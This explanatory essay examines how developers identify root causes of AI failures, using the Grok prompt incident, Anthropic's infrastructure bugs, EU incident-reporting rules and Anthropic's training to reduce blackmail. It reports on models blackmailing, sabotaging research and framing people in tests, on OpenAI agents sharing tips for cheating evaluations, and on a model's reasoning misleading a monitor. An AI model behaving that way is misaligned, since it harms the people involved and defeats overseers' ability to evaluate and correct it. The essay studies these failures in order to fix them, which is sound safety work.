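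R. G. Collingwood argued in 1940 that each person should identify the cause as the condition they could have changed. In his example, a car skids on a bend and overturns. The driver should say that the cause was taking the bend too fast, the road surveyor should blame the road's surface, and the manufacturer should blame the car's design.

James Woodward discussed two further criteria in a 2010 paper on causation in biology. A causal relationship is stable if it continues to hold when the background conditions change. A cause is specific if changing it in many different ways produces correspondingly different effects. In Woodward's example, a radio's tuning dial is a more specific cause of what we hear than its on/off switch, because the dial gives much finer control.

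### What the criteria pick in the Grok case

On 7 July 2025, a code change that xAI made upstream of Grok added outdated instructions to the bot's prompt. According to the statement Engadget quoted, the update was live for 16 hours. Two of the three instructions xAI blamed look harmless. Grok was supposed to reflect the "tone, context and language of the post", and to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. xAI said the instructions led Grok to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, instead of responding responsibly or refusing.

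At least three factors combined to cause the failure: the outdated instructions, the hateful posts in the thread, and a model that followed its prompt too readily. Which one counts as the root cause depends on the criterion used.

If we choose the factor that departed from normal, the root cause is the instructions, because they were new that week and were not supposed to be there, while the hateful posts and the compliant model were nothing new. If we instead choose the factor someone could control, the answer depends on the person. An engineer on duty could remove the instructions but could not retrain the model, and a user could change only the posts.

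The model's compliance is the more stable cause. A model that follows its prompt so readily can go wrong with many different prompts, and Grok had already done so in May 2025, when a different, unauthorised edit to its prompt led it to bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. The three lines might have had no effect on a model that was better at resisting them. The most specific cause, oddly, is the posts in the thread. Because Grok echoed them, changing a post changed what Grok wrote, whereas the instructions worked more like a switch that turned the echoing on or off.

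Few people would call the users' posts the root cause, so specificity is a poor criterion for judging responsibility. It is more useful for explaining why Grok wrote a particular reply. Normality is probably the best criterion for finding a quick fix, and stability for predicting what will go wrong next. If a developer's proposed root cause meets only one criterion, the developer should say which, because readers may assume it meets the others too.

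### The case against the label

Richard Cook, an anaesthetist who studied accidents, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that attributing an accident to a root cause is fundamentally wrong. He wrote that complex systems such as hospitals always contain hidden faults, but layers of defence keep any one of them from doing much harm, so an accident happens only when several faults combine.

The fact that every accident combines several factors proves very little by itself, but Cook also makes a factual claim about defences. If a system has several defences that normally work, an accident requires several abnormal events, so abnormality can no longer single out one of them as the root cause. Some AI failures fit this description well. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced a bug into its coding tool, Claude Code, that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning and made it forgetful. According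 to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and employees' own use of the product. Anthropic still wrote of confirming "the root cause", meaning the bug.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, objects that an accident can happen without any part failing. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. When the lander's legs unfolded, their sensors probably sent a brief false signal, as engineers knew they might. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and switched off the engines while the lander was still in the air. Each part worked as specified, so the fault was in how the parts worked together.

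Leveson also argues that where investigators stop is largely arbitrary. They work backwards from the accident until they run out of information or reach an event that looks familiar, that they know how to fix, or that their organisation finds acceptable to blame. xAI stopped at a code path that it described as independent of the language model. Because xAI sells access to that model, it had an obvious interest in stopping there, although this does not make its explanation false.

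Hospitals in many countries must carry out a root cause analysis after serious accidents. In *The problem with root cause analysis* (2017), Mohammad Farhad Peerally and colleagues argue that the name encourages a search for a single cause, and that the resulting reports often lead to weak remedies. In another 2017 study, Kathryn Kellogg and colleagues reviewed 302 such analyses from one American hospital system. The most common remedies included more training and reminders of existing policy, and the same types of accident kept happening.

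This is fairly good evidence that hospitals use the method badly, but much weaker evidence that the accidents had no root causes. The study had no comparison group of hospitals that used another method, and an accident can recur because nobody fixed a cause that investigators had correctly identified.

In August 2026 OpenAI published a technical report on its models' attack on Hugging Face, with separate lessons for containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response.

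### What a named cause is good for

A list of ten contributing factors can leave nobody responsible for any of them. Peerally and colleagues acknowledge this, calling it "the problem of many hands". When investigators name one factor as the root cause, a particular team knows what to repair and outsiders have a definite claim to check.

Some failures can also be traced to one recent change. *Site Reliability Engineering*, a 2016 book by Google engineers, estimates that about 70% of outages result from changes to a live system. If a service worked yesterday and fails today, and only one thing has changed, that change explains the difference. The failure also depends on other conditions, as a match needs oxygen to burn, but those conditions were already present when the service worked.

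The argument works less well for a new model, since a training run changes all the weights at once. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, distinguishes failures of the trained model itself from software and hardware faults that can disrupt the system running it. Engineers have established standards for dealing with those faults. A failure of the trained model requires a weakness in it, an input that triggers that weakness, and later checks that fail to compensate for the resulting error. Burton also points out that training data take the place of a detailed specification of what the model should do.

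We should expect root-cause claims about infrastructure to hold up more often than claims about a model's character, even though both kinds of failure have several component causes. When a server sends a request to the wrong machine, engineers can say what should have happened and restore it, but nobody has specified the correct amount of flattery for a model that flatters its users too much.

### Five tests for a root cause

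The criteria and the objections suggest five tests that a factor should pass before a developer calls it the root cause of a stated failure:

1. Removal. When we take only this factor out of the failing system, does the failure nearly disappear?
2. Insertion. When we put only this factor into a system that works normally, does the failure appear?
3. Stability. Do both results hold for other prompts, settings and versions of the model?
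4. No redundant route. Have we looked for a second sufficient cause of the same failure, including in conditions that the removal test did not cover, and found none?
5. A normal state. Can we say what should have been there instead, on grounds that we could have given before the failure?

There is no natural cut-off for "nearly disappear", so the developer should give the attributable fraction.

Removing a suspected cause from a failing system and inserting it into a working one are separate tests only if the two systems also differ in other ways. Suppose a developer removes a line from the prompt, sees the failure stop, and then puts the line back. Both steps compare the same two systems, so apart from chance their results must agree. Inserting the line into last month's working release is more informative, because it shows whether the line causes the failure only in combination with something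 that has changed since.

When a failure needs two factors, A and B, together, the system's normal state determines whether either is the root cause, a question Mackie's formula left open. If B is part of the normal system and A is not, A passes the insertion test, and there is nothing to restore for B because it is already normal. If both are abnormal, neither passes the insertion test, and the failure had two contributing factors.

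If factors are simply on or off, at most one can pass all five tests, unless one factor brings about the other. Suppose A and B both passed and neither brought about the other. A normal system would contain neither, and adding either one alone would make it fail. If those effects are stable, removing A from a system that has both leaves B to cause the failure, so A does not pass the removal test. In xAI's case, the code update brought in the outdated instructions, so removing the update removes them too, and both could pass.

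In the running example, the defective reward should be called the largest contributing factor, not the root cause. Removing it prevents 86% of the failures, and adding it alone raises the failure rate from 1 to 10 per 1,000. But its effect is more than three times as large when the training data include reused outputs, and those outputs cause some failures without it.

### Three bugs in Claude's infrastructure

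In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some suspected Anthropic was throttling its models or had quietly replaced them. Anthropic found three separate bugs in the systems that run the models. Its status-page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), refers to "root causes" in the plural.

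The earliest bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. According to Anthropic's postmortem, it began on 5 August and affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic balanced load between servers made the misrouting far more common. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. These percentages measure how many requests met the bug, not how many answers were bad or would have been bad anyway.

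Even in this simple case, the root cause depends on what is being explained. The routing error explains why any requests went to the wrong servers, while the load-balancing change explains why complaints surged at the end of August.

The second bug was a misconfiguration of servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters. It affected Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September, and Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for a few days.

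The history of the remaining bug begins in December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable next word, even with the randomness setting at zero, when they should always have chosen it. Engineers added a workaround and later traced the problem to a mismatch in numerical precision. Two parts of the calculation rounded numbers differently, so they could identify different words as the most probable.

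In late August 2025 Anthropic corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chips. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable words, and the bug sometimes made that method return completely wrong results. Claude Haiku 3.5 produced worse answers for almost two weeks. Anthropic rolled back the change and then switched to an exact method, which is slightly slower.

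The precision mismatch did cause the earlier problem, and correcting it fixed a real fault. But the workaround had been suppressing the effects of a second fault as well, so good answers while it was in place were not evidence that the mismatch was the only fault. The mistaken belief that the mismatch was the only root cause, and so the only reason for the workaround, became a contributing factor in the next failure.

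| Test | Routing error | TPU misconfiguration | Compiler bug | Grok's outdated instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large effect on removal? | Yes, for misrouted requests | Yes, for stray characters | Yes | Yes according to xAI, which gave no rates |
| Effect on insertion? | Yes | Yes, symptoms began with the faulty settings | No, the workaround hid it | Probably, but xAI had also changed another instruction days earlier |
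| Stable across backgrounds? | Mostly, though traffic determined its reach | Yes, across three models on the affected servers | No, it depended on batch size and model configuration | Doubtful, it depended on the thread and probably on the model |
| No redundant route? | None known for this symptom | None known for this symptom | None known after the precision fix | No, another prompt edit led to offensive posts in May |
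| Clear normal state? | Yes, the intended server | Yes, the correct settings | Yes, the exact calculation | Partly, the intended prompt |
| Root cause? | Yes, of the misrouting | Yes | No, a contributing factor | Not established |

None of the three bugs would count as the root cause if the failure were defined as "Claude's answers have got worse", because the other two would still cause it. InfoQ quotes Anthropic as saying that the bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms and at different rates, so the reports "didn't point to any single cause". Dividing the complaint into narrower failures made it possible to find a root cause for two of them. A developer could abuse this by defining each failure so narrowly that some factor always qualifies, so the definition should be based on the symptoms rather than the suspected cause.

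The compiler bug does poorly in the table because it did no visible harm while the workaround was in place. The August update that removed the workaround does better on insertion and removal, since the failure began with the update and ended when Anthropic rolled it back. Yet calling the update the root cause would suggest that the previous version was sound, when it contained a hidden fault that any later cleanup of the code might have exposed. For the team that maintains the compiler, the compiler bug is the obvious cause to name, as Collingwood would have predicted. The software developer Mike Hearn, whom InfoQ also quotes, pointed to an apparent absence of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual pieces of code. An absence of this kind is also a slice of the pie.

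### Why the Grok finding remains uncertain

xAI's account has much in its favour. Grok began to misbehave within hours of the update, and the ablations are removal tests of the right kind. But the background was not stable. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI had changed Grok's public instructions to say that it should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Czopek adds that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably also played a role.

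The posts may therefore have needed both the new public instruction and the outdated lines. xAI could have tested this by running the model with both, with each alone, and with neither. The outdated lines would be a strong candidate for the root cause if they produced the posts without the public instruction, but both would be contributing factors if the posts appeared only when the two were combined. xAI published no failure rates, so outsiders cannot tell which is right.

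xAI removed the outdated code, restructured the system around it and published a new system prompt. Any of these changes could have helped, so the repair also doesn't show whether one factor was the root cause.

Anthropic's 2026 account of Claude Code describes a combination of this kind more openly. Besides the bug that deleted reasoning, the company had lowered the model's default effort and added an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words or fewer. Anthropic says this instruction harmed coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". Weeks of internal testing before release had found no problem. Later, when Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop. Removal may have revealed the problem only because the tests were broader, so this is not clear evidence that removal works better than insertion.

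The change in default effort was not a defect, because nothing malfunctioned. Anthropic traded some intelligence for speed, then reversed the change after users disliked it. Anthropic can fairly call the decision a cause of the complaints, but whether it was a departure from normal depends on what users were entitled to expect.

### What incident rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to report serious incidents. Companies can sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) to show that they comply. Measure 9.2 of the code lists what signatories must report. Item 8 requires "a root cause analysis with a description of the model's outputs" behind the incident and "the factors that contributed to their generation". These factors include "the inputs used and any failures or circumventions of systemic risk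 mitigations".

The heading is singular but the content is a list of factors, so a company that reported only one factor when it knew of others would not satisfy the wording. Elsewhere the code defines a source of systemic risk as a factor that might create such a risk "alone or in combination with other factors", which is close to the language of component causes. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, the template that the Commission published on 4 November 2025 follows the code's list. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* reproduces the root cause analysis item word for word.

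The Future of Life Institute's summary, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), lists "root cause analysis" among the required details but doesn't mention that the analysis includes contributing factors. Someone who read only this summary might reasonably think the code requires identifying a single cause.

The timetable allows time for a proper investigation. An initial report is due within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. It must describe the chain of events but need not include the root cause analysis. Updates follow at least every four weeks, and the analysis is due in the final report, no later than 60 days after the company has resolved the incident. An incident counts as resolved once the company has adopted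 corrective measures, so the company will have chosen a fix before the analysis is due and may be tempted to call whatever it fixed the root cause.

Separate rules cover high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts a malfunction as a cause if "without it, the harm in its concrete form would not have occurred", or probably would not have. This is Hume's definition again, which allows many causes of the same harm. If an AI system misreads a medical scan, the misreading still counts as a cause when a doctor makes the final, mistaken decision.

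The words "in its concrete form" let the definition handle some cases with backup causes. If one fault causes an accident today and another would have caused a similar accident next week, today's fault still counts, because next week's accident would have been a different event. But if two faults are each enough to cause the same harm at the same moment, the definition, taken literally, counts neither.

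The draft also limits how a company may investigate. The company must inform the authorities before making any change that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, such as updating software, changing the configuration, overwriting training data or modifying logs. A removal test on the live system could easily fall under this rule, so it is safer to save an exact copy and test that. The European Commission said the rules would apply from August 2026, but an amending law published that July gave companies more time to meet some of the Act's obligations, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains.

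American state laws require developers to say much less about causes, and neither California's nor New York's requires a root cause analysis. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline.

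Many incidents also fall outside these laws. In 2026 OpenAI's agents used a German programming wiki to exchange tips on cheating in their evaluations. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, said that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but European law may have gaps too. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be.

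OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* followed on 16 September 2026, along with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. The framework sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases of misalignment. It is voluntary, so regulators cannot use it to demand an analysis that OpenAI decides not to publish.

### How to word a finding

A finding that would satisfy the European wording need not name a root cause at all. For the running example, a developer could write:

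On the stated prompts and settings, the model failed in 35 of every 1,000 runs. A defective reward and the reuse of earlier models' outputs as training data both contributed. Replacing the reward alone lowered the rate to 5 per 1,000, removing the reused outputs alone lowered it to 10, and doing both lowered it to 1. At least 20 of the 35 failures would not have happened with only one of the factors. We trained one model for each combination, so some of these differences may reflect chance in training.

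If one factor passes all five tests, the developer can use the stronger term, provided that the finding also states the comparison and the conditions that the factor needed. For the stray characters in Claude's answers, it might read:

> The root cause of the stray characters, relative to the configuration in use before 25 August, was an incorrect setting on our TPU servers. The setting produced them in three models, and restoring the earlier configuration stopped them. We found no other source of them. We had no automatic check for such characters, which allowed the problem to continue until 2 September.

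## Choosing which factor to fix

A developer can repair a model without settling which factor, if any, was the root cause, because removing any one component disables every causal pie that contains it. Wensink, Westendorp and Baudisch (2014), in *The causal pie model*, say that there is no "most causative cause". Predation, for example, requires prey as well as a predator, so even the predator does not qualify. On this view, the developer can remove whichever component is easiest or safest to remove, and need not find the others.

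That is enough only if no other pie can produce the same failure, and most failures have several.

### Covering every sufficient cause

Suppose a failure has three sufficient causes: A together with B, A together with C, and D alone.

{A, B}, {A, C}, {D}

Removing A disables the first two, but D still produces the failure. To end the failure altogether, the developer has to remove at least one component from each set. D has to go, because its set contains nothing else. Removing A deals with both of the other sets, and a developer who cannot remove A must remove B and C instead. The smallest complete choices are therefore

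{A, D} and {B, C, D}

Fixing A alone and fixing B and C together both count as smallest because neither option includes a fix that could be left out. The option with two fixes may well be the better choice. If A comes from pretraining and B and C are lines in a system prompt, deleting two lines is far cheaper than pretraining a new model.

Engineers make the same calculation with fault trees, diagrams that break down a system's failure into combinations of smaller failures. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) uses the example of a "fish doorbell" in Utrecht. An underwater camera shows fish waiting at a lock. Members of the public can ring a virtual bell when they see one, or the lock's operator can watch the camera directly. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both fail to act. Each of these two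 sets of failures is a minimal cut set, the fault-tree name for a sufficient cause. Caltais and colleagues note that analysts treat each cut set as a potential root cause, so a root cause is a whole pie here too, as in Lourenço and colleagues' definition.

The counterpart of a minimal cut set is a minimal path set, a smallest set of parts that keeps the system working as long as none of them fails. For the doorbell, this is either the electricity and the public or the electricity and the operator. *BFL* (2022), a paper on a logic for fault trees, gives an example with two cut sets of two events each and no shared events. The example has four minimal path sets, one for each way of picking one event from each cut set.

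IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* calls a cut set with one member, such as D, a single point of failure with no redundancy. Engineers use "redundancy" here to mean backup protection, whereas in a causal pie model it means another way for the failure to occur.

Standard fault trees also assume that removing a fault never does harm. The pie model allows for harm because a slice can be the absence of a factor. In the five-pie example from *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, the exposure E causes disease together with a factor U₁, but the absence of E causes it together with another factor, U₆. Removing E from someone who has U₆ would complete the second pie. U₁ is a safer target because removing it blocks two pies and can't complete any.

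Complete coverage isn't always worth the effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is present in half of all runs, B and C in 20% each and D in 1%, all independently. The model then fails in about 19% of runs. Removing only A lowers this to 1%, and removing only D lowers it to 18%. The developer can reasonably stop after removing A if the failure is an unwanted goblin, but a 1% failure rate is far too high if the failure is an attack on somebody's computers.

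### Removing, adding and blocking

The calculation requires a complete list of the pies, and nobody has one for a neural network. Developers therefore also use fixes that do not depend on knowing the causes. Besides removing a component, they can add something that prevents the failure, such as better training, or block the bad output before it does harm.

All three amount to removing a slice. Adding protective training removes the absence of that training. Blocking removes a later step that many pies share, such as sending the email. Caltais and colleagues similarly treat the events in the middle of a fault tree as real events that someone can intervene on. An automatic fish detector, for example, would repair the alert without making the public or the operator any more attentive.

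In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) give an unusually direct comparison of removing and adding training text. They pretrained fairly small language models (6.9 billion weights), varying only the text about AI. They then gave each model a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios, and recorded how often it chose the misaligned one.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
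|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text. The researchers had written almost 3,000 documents for each question in the first column, so the 9% could partly reflect training for the test. The second column is more convincing because they wrote no documents for those questions. Still, the result for the model trained on ordinary text was not far from the 50% that random guessing would give, and choosing between two described actions is much simpler than working as an agent.

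Adding good documents was also easier late in pretraining. After the same further training, the misalignment rate was 13.2% when the documents had been present throughout pretraining and 15.2% when they had appeared only in the last 1% of it. Filtering requires pretraining the model again, which took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text. But adding documents lowered the average score on seven capability tests by two to four percentage points, compared with about one point for filtering. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per condition, so some of these smaller differences may be noise.

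Blocking has the widest coverage, in theory. A filter that deleted creature words from ChatGPT's answers would remove goblins whatever combination of factors produced them, including combinations nobody has discovered. It would also ruin conversations about fantasy games. Software engineers face the same trade-off when they disable vulnerable code until a patch is ready. *Talos* (2017), which describes a tool for generating such workarounds, reports that workarounds that change a program's settings cover very few vulnerabilities, but people use them because they take no work from the developer. The tool was meant to produce workarounds that covered more vulnerabilities, took little effort and introduced no new bugs.

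A block can also fail for the same reason as the model. The model's reasoning misled the monitor that Anthropic tested on the Mythos 5 incident. A block that works can also hide the underlying fault, as the workaround on Anthropic's TPU servers did for months.

### When fixing one cause strengthens another

Choosing {A, D} ends the failure only if the pies stay the same after the fix. Retraining a model can change them.

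Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* with image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. They studied shortcuts, unintended rules that a model learns because they happen to work on its training data. The classifiers had to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. The researchers pasted each car onto a background and put another object next to it. In the training pictures, the background and the object each matched the type of car 95% of the time, so a hatchback usually stood in an alley near a fire hydrant and a truck on a forest road near a cow.

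A model with standard training got 97.6% of such pictures right. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was misleading, by 11.2 when only the object was, and by 69.2 when both were. Its error rates in these three cases were therefore about 18%, 14% and 72%. The last rate is about 40 points higher than the other two combined. If the groups of pictures were otherwise alike, the model got at least 40% of the pictures with two misleading cues wrong only because both cues were misleading.

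The researchers then tried four methods for reducing a model's reliance on a shortcut, all of which need labels identifying the shortcut in the training pictures. When one method had labels only for the objects, the accuracy lost to a misleading object fell from 11.0 points to 0.5, but the accuracy lost to a misleading background rose from 15.4 points to 31.4. All four methods had this effect, and labelling only the backgrounds likewise increased reliance on the objects. Presumably training still favoured any cue that predicted the answer, so a model that relied less on one cue relied more on the other.

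Training with labels for both shortcuts reduced both losses, but overall accuracy on pictures like the training set dropped to between 71% and 92%, depending on the method. The partial fixes all improved accuracy on pictures in which both cues were misleading. Whether a partial fix is worth having depends on how often each kind of picture comes up. In the training data, pictures with one misleading cue were 38 times as common as pictures with two.

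This is good evidence about image classifiers, but much less is known about language models. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of shortcuts in language models, leaves measuring how shortcuts influence one another to future research. It adds that the problem is harder when nobody knows what the shortcut is, as is usually the case when a chatbot misbehaves. If OpenAI had penalised the word "goblin" but kept a reward that favoured creatures in general, the model might have mentioned other creatures, such as raccoons, more often.

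### How Anthropic reduced blackmail

Anthropic's work on blackmail is one of the best-documented attempts to choose a fix for a failure with uncertain causes. The failure first appeared in tests that, according to Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, deliberately left models no other way to achieve their goals. In the technical version of *Teaching Claude why*, from May 2026, Anthropic describes three hypotheses about why its Claude 4 models resorted to it:

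1. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally encouraged such behaviour.
2. The behaviour had spread from other training, such as training to make the model more capable.
3. The safety training had gaps, and in situations that it did not cover, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

Anthropic now thinks the third is largely responsible. The vast majority of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools, whereas in the blackmail test the model is an agent that can read and send email.

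In a test that tempted Claude Sonnet 4 to sabotage cancer research, the model misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Its safety training seems to have been partly tied to the Claude character. In the shorter version of the post, Anthropic adds that it ran a scaled-down version of its later training on a smaller model, and misbehaviour fell only slightly before levelling off. This suggests that the safety training was too weak to remove the behaviour, rather than the source of it.

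The case against the second hypothesis is weaker. Anthropic argues that reinforcement learning is unlikely to be the source of the problem because alignment kept improving during it. But the experiment it describes used only training environments that target harmlessness. The second hypothesis is about training for capabilities, which the experiment left out, so the experiment could hardly have shown that such training did any damage.

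To find a fix, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 on various sets of extra data. It measured the model's average rate of misbehaviour on three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The rate was 22% before the extra training.

Anthropic tried the obvious fix of training on near-copies of the tests. It generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it had resisted the temptation. This lowered the failure rate only to 15%.

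The next version used the same kind of scenario but better answers. The model wrote them with extra instructions in its system prompt, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to work within established rules. Anthropic deleted these instructions before training. The answers showed the same good behaviour, but more of them explained the ethical reasons for it, and the rate fell to about 3%. With almost three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

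Anthropic then found a more efficient dataset that is very different from the tests. In it, a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and asks the model for advice. The model has no tools and nothing to gain. Training on three million tokens of this advice (a token is a word or part of one) worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies of the tests. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated test of its behaviour.

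In the last step of preparing the dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the data still contained advice about dilemmas, but the rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. Leaving out an earlier step, in which Claude improved the users' questions, raised the rate only to 2%.

In separate experiments, Anthropic took models that had only been pretrained and trained them further on documents about the constitution and fictional stories in which AIs behave well. A large set of these texts lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories targeted blackmail.

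| Training added | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies of the tests, 30 million tokens | Average of three tests | 22% | 15% |
| Near-copies with ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | Average of three tests | 22% | about 3% |
| Near-copies with ethical reasoning, about 85 million tokens | Average of three tests | 22% | about 1% |
| Advice to users, 3 million tokens | Average of three tests | 22% | about 1% |
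| Advice to users without the final rewriting | Average of three tests | 22% | 19% |
| Documents and stories | Blackmail only | 65% | 19% |

These reductions can't be added together, because they come from different starting models and different tests. The documents and stories removed 46 percentage points, and the near-copies with ethical reasoning removed 19. Their sum, 65, matches the starting blackmail rate by coincidence and does not predict what a model with both kinds of training would do.

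Anthropic does report that its methods build on one another. To study this, it prepared four versions of a smaller model. One had only generic chat training, one also had the documents, and two had the documents plus different kinds of better chat training. No version had the better chat training without the documents, so this factorial experiment is also missing a cell and cannot show how much of the benefit depends on combining the documents with better chat training.

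### Evil AI stories or missing training?

Most readers saw a simpler explanation. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) traces the behaviour to decades of science fiction and internet discussions of machines such as Skynet and HAL 9000, and concludes that the fix is "to write a better script".

Anthropic also gives fiction a role, but a smaller one. It thinks the model "most likely learned these expectations for AIs through science fiction stories", and that safety training failed to replace them when the model acts as an agent. These explanations are compatible, since both factors can belong to the same causal pie, along with a scenario in which the model is threatened with replacement and has access to compromising emails.

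Which factor counts as the cause depends on which models we compare. Stories about evil AI explain why Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people when a model that had never read them might not have. They are a poor explanation for why later Claude models did not, because the internet presumably contains more such stories every year. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test, according to Anthropic, and the biggest change was the training it added.

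The Next Web reports that other companies' models also resorted to blackmail, at rates of 96% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta. The stories and the gap in safety training could explain these rates equally well, because the models learned from much the same internet and their developers may also have relied mainly on chats for safety training.

The fiction made the headlines for understandable reasons. A story about a murderous computer is easier to picture than missing training data, and people tend to blame something that happened rather than something that didn't. Blaming fiction also places the origin of the problem outside the company, although Anthropic said openly that its own safety training had fallen short.

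The best way to test the fiction hypothesis is to remove the fiction. Anthropic's experiments added better stories, so the most relevant evidence comes from Tice and colleagues. In their small models, filtering out text about AI prevented 31% of the misaligned choices on one set of questions and 45% on the other. That makes such text a plausible contributing factor. But the filter removed favourable and neutral discussions of AI as well as negative ones, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of text about evil AI.

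The insertion test gave a weaker result. Extra documents about misaligned AI raised the rate from 45% to 51% on questions that matched them and had no effect on the others. After further training, the model that had seen those documents misbehaved less than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. If so, whether such documents increase or help reduce misbehaviour could depend on the training that follows.

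The Next Web acknowledges that the fiction explanation is plausible but may not be complete, which is about right. A developer who chose a fix based on the headline would start deleting science fiction from the training data, which is probably the less effective fix.

### Whether a cure identifies the cause

By the definition of a cause used here, a lack of aspirin is a component cause of any headache that aspirin would have relieved, though few people would call it a cause. The same is true of the absence of any other remedy that would have worked. The component causes of Claude's blackmail therefore include the absence of ethical advice, of uplifting stories and of someone checking its outgoing email.

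A successful fix therefore always identifies a cause, but often a trivial one. To claim that missing training explains the failure, the developer must also show that there was reason beforehand to include that training. This is the fifth test for a root cause. Safety training that covers only chats is a fairly good candidate, because anyone planning to release a model as an agent could have noticed the gap. But nobody would have identified the lack of three million tokens of advice about other people's dilemmas as a gap in Claude's training beforehand.

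Anthropic's results also don't fit its explanation perfectly. If the model misbehaved because it lacked training with tools, adding tools to the training should have helped a great deal. Anthropic added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to its chat exercises and saw what it calls a "small but significant" improvement. The advice dataset nearly eliminated the misbehaviour, although it contained no agents. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the tools in the chat exercises were never useful for the task. But it suggests that the problem went beyond tool use, and that the model mostly lacked principles it could apply in an unfamiliar setting. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot fully explain why several of its methods work.

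The experiments by Tice and colleagues show even more clearly that a fix can work without removing the suspected cause. Their most effective fix added the good documents and left all the ordinary text about AI in place. Filtering out that text as well gave about the same result. The text therefore accounted for about a third of the misaligned choices in a model trained without the good documents, but almost none in a model trained with them.

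If a fix aimed at one component works, the developer learns that the component mattered. General training in good behaviour can also prevent failures from combinations of factors that nobody has identified, but because it is so broad, its success is weak evidence of which combination was responsible. For a model that millions of people use, preventing more failures is usually worth more than explaining them. Anthropic describes its standard process as proposing a root cause, testing it, for instance by training with and without a suspected environment, and only then looking for solutions. In the blackmail case, however, much of the evidence for the cause came from the solutions themselves.

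A developer with enough computing power could apply the general fix to the released model and study the cause on copies. Doing this for Claude's blackmail would take at least four models. Two would be pretrained with the evil AI stories and two without, and one model in each pair would get safety training for agents.

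## Testing a claim that the cause has been removed

Developers usually announce that they have removed the root cause, whichever factor they chose to fix. That claim can mean any of four things, and it can be true in one sense and false in the others.

| What the developer may mean | What would show it |
|---|---|
| The factor is gone from the training process | Records of the data, rewards and code behind the current model |
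| The factor's trace is gone from the model | A comparison with a similar model that never had the factor |
| The failure no longer appears on known tests | Enough clean runs of tests that the old model still fails |
| The failure will not recur in use | Tests under the conditions of real use, and monitoring after release |

OpenAI removed the reward behind its models' goblin habit, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and picked up the habit anyway. A failure can also stop while a suspected cause remains. Claude stopped blackmailing people in tests, although stories about evil AI presumably remained in its pretraining data.

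### What zero failures can show
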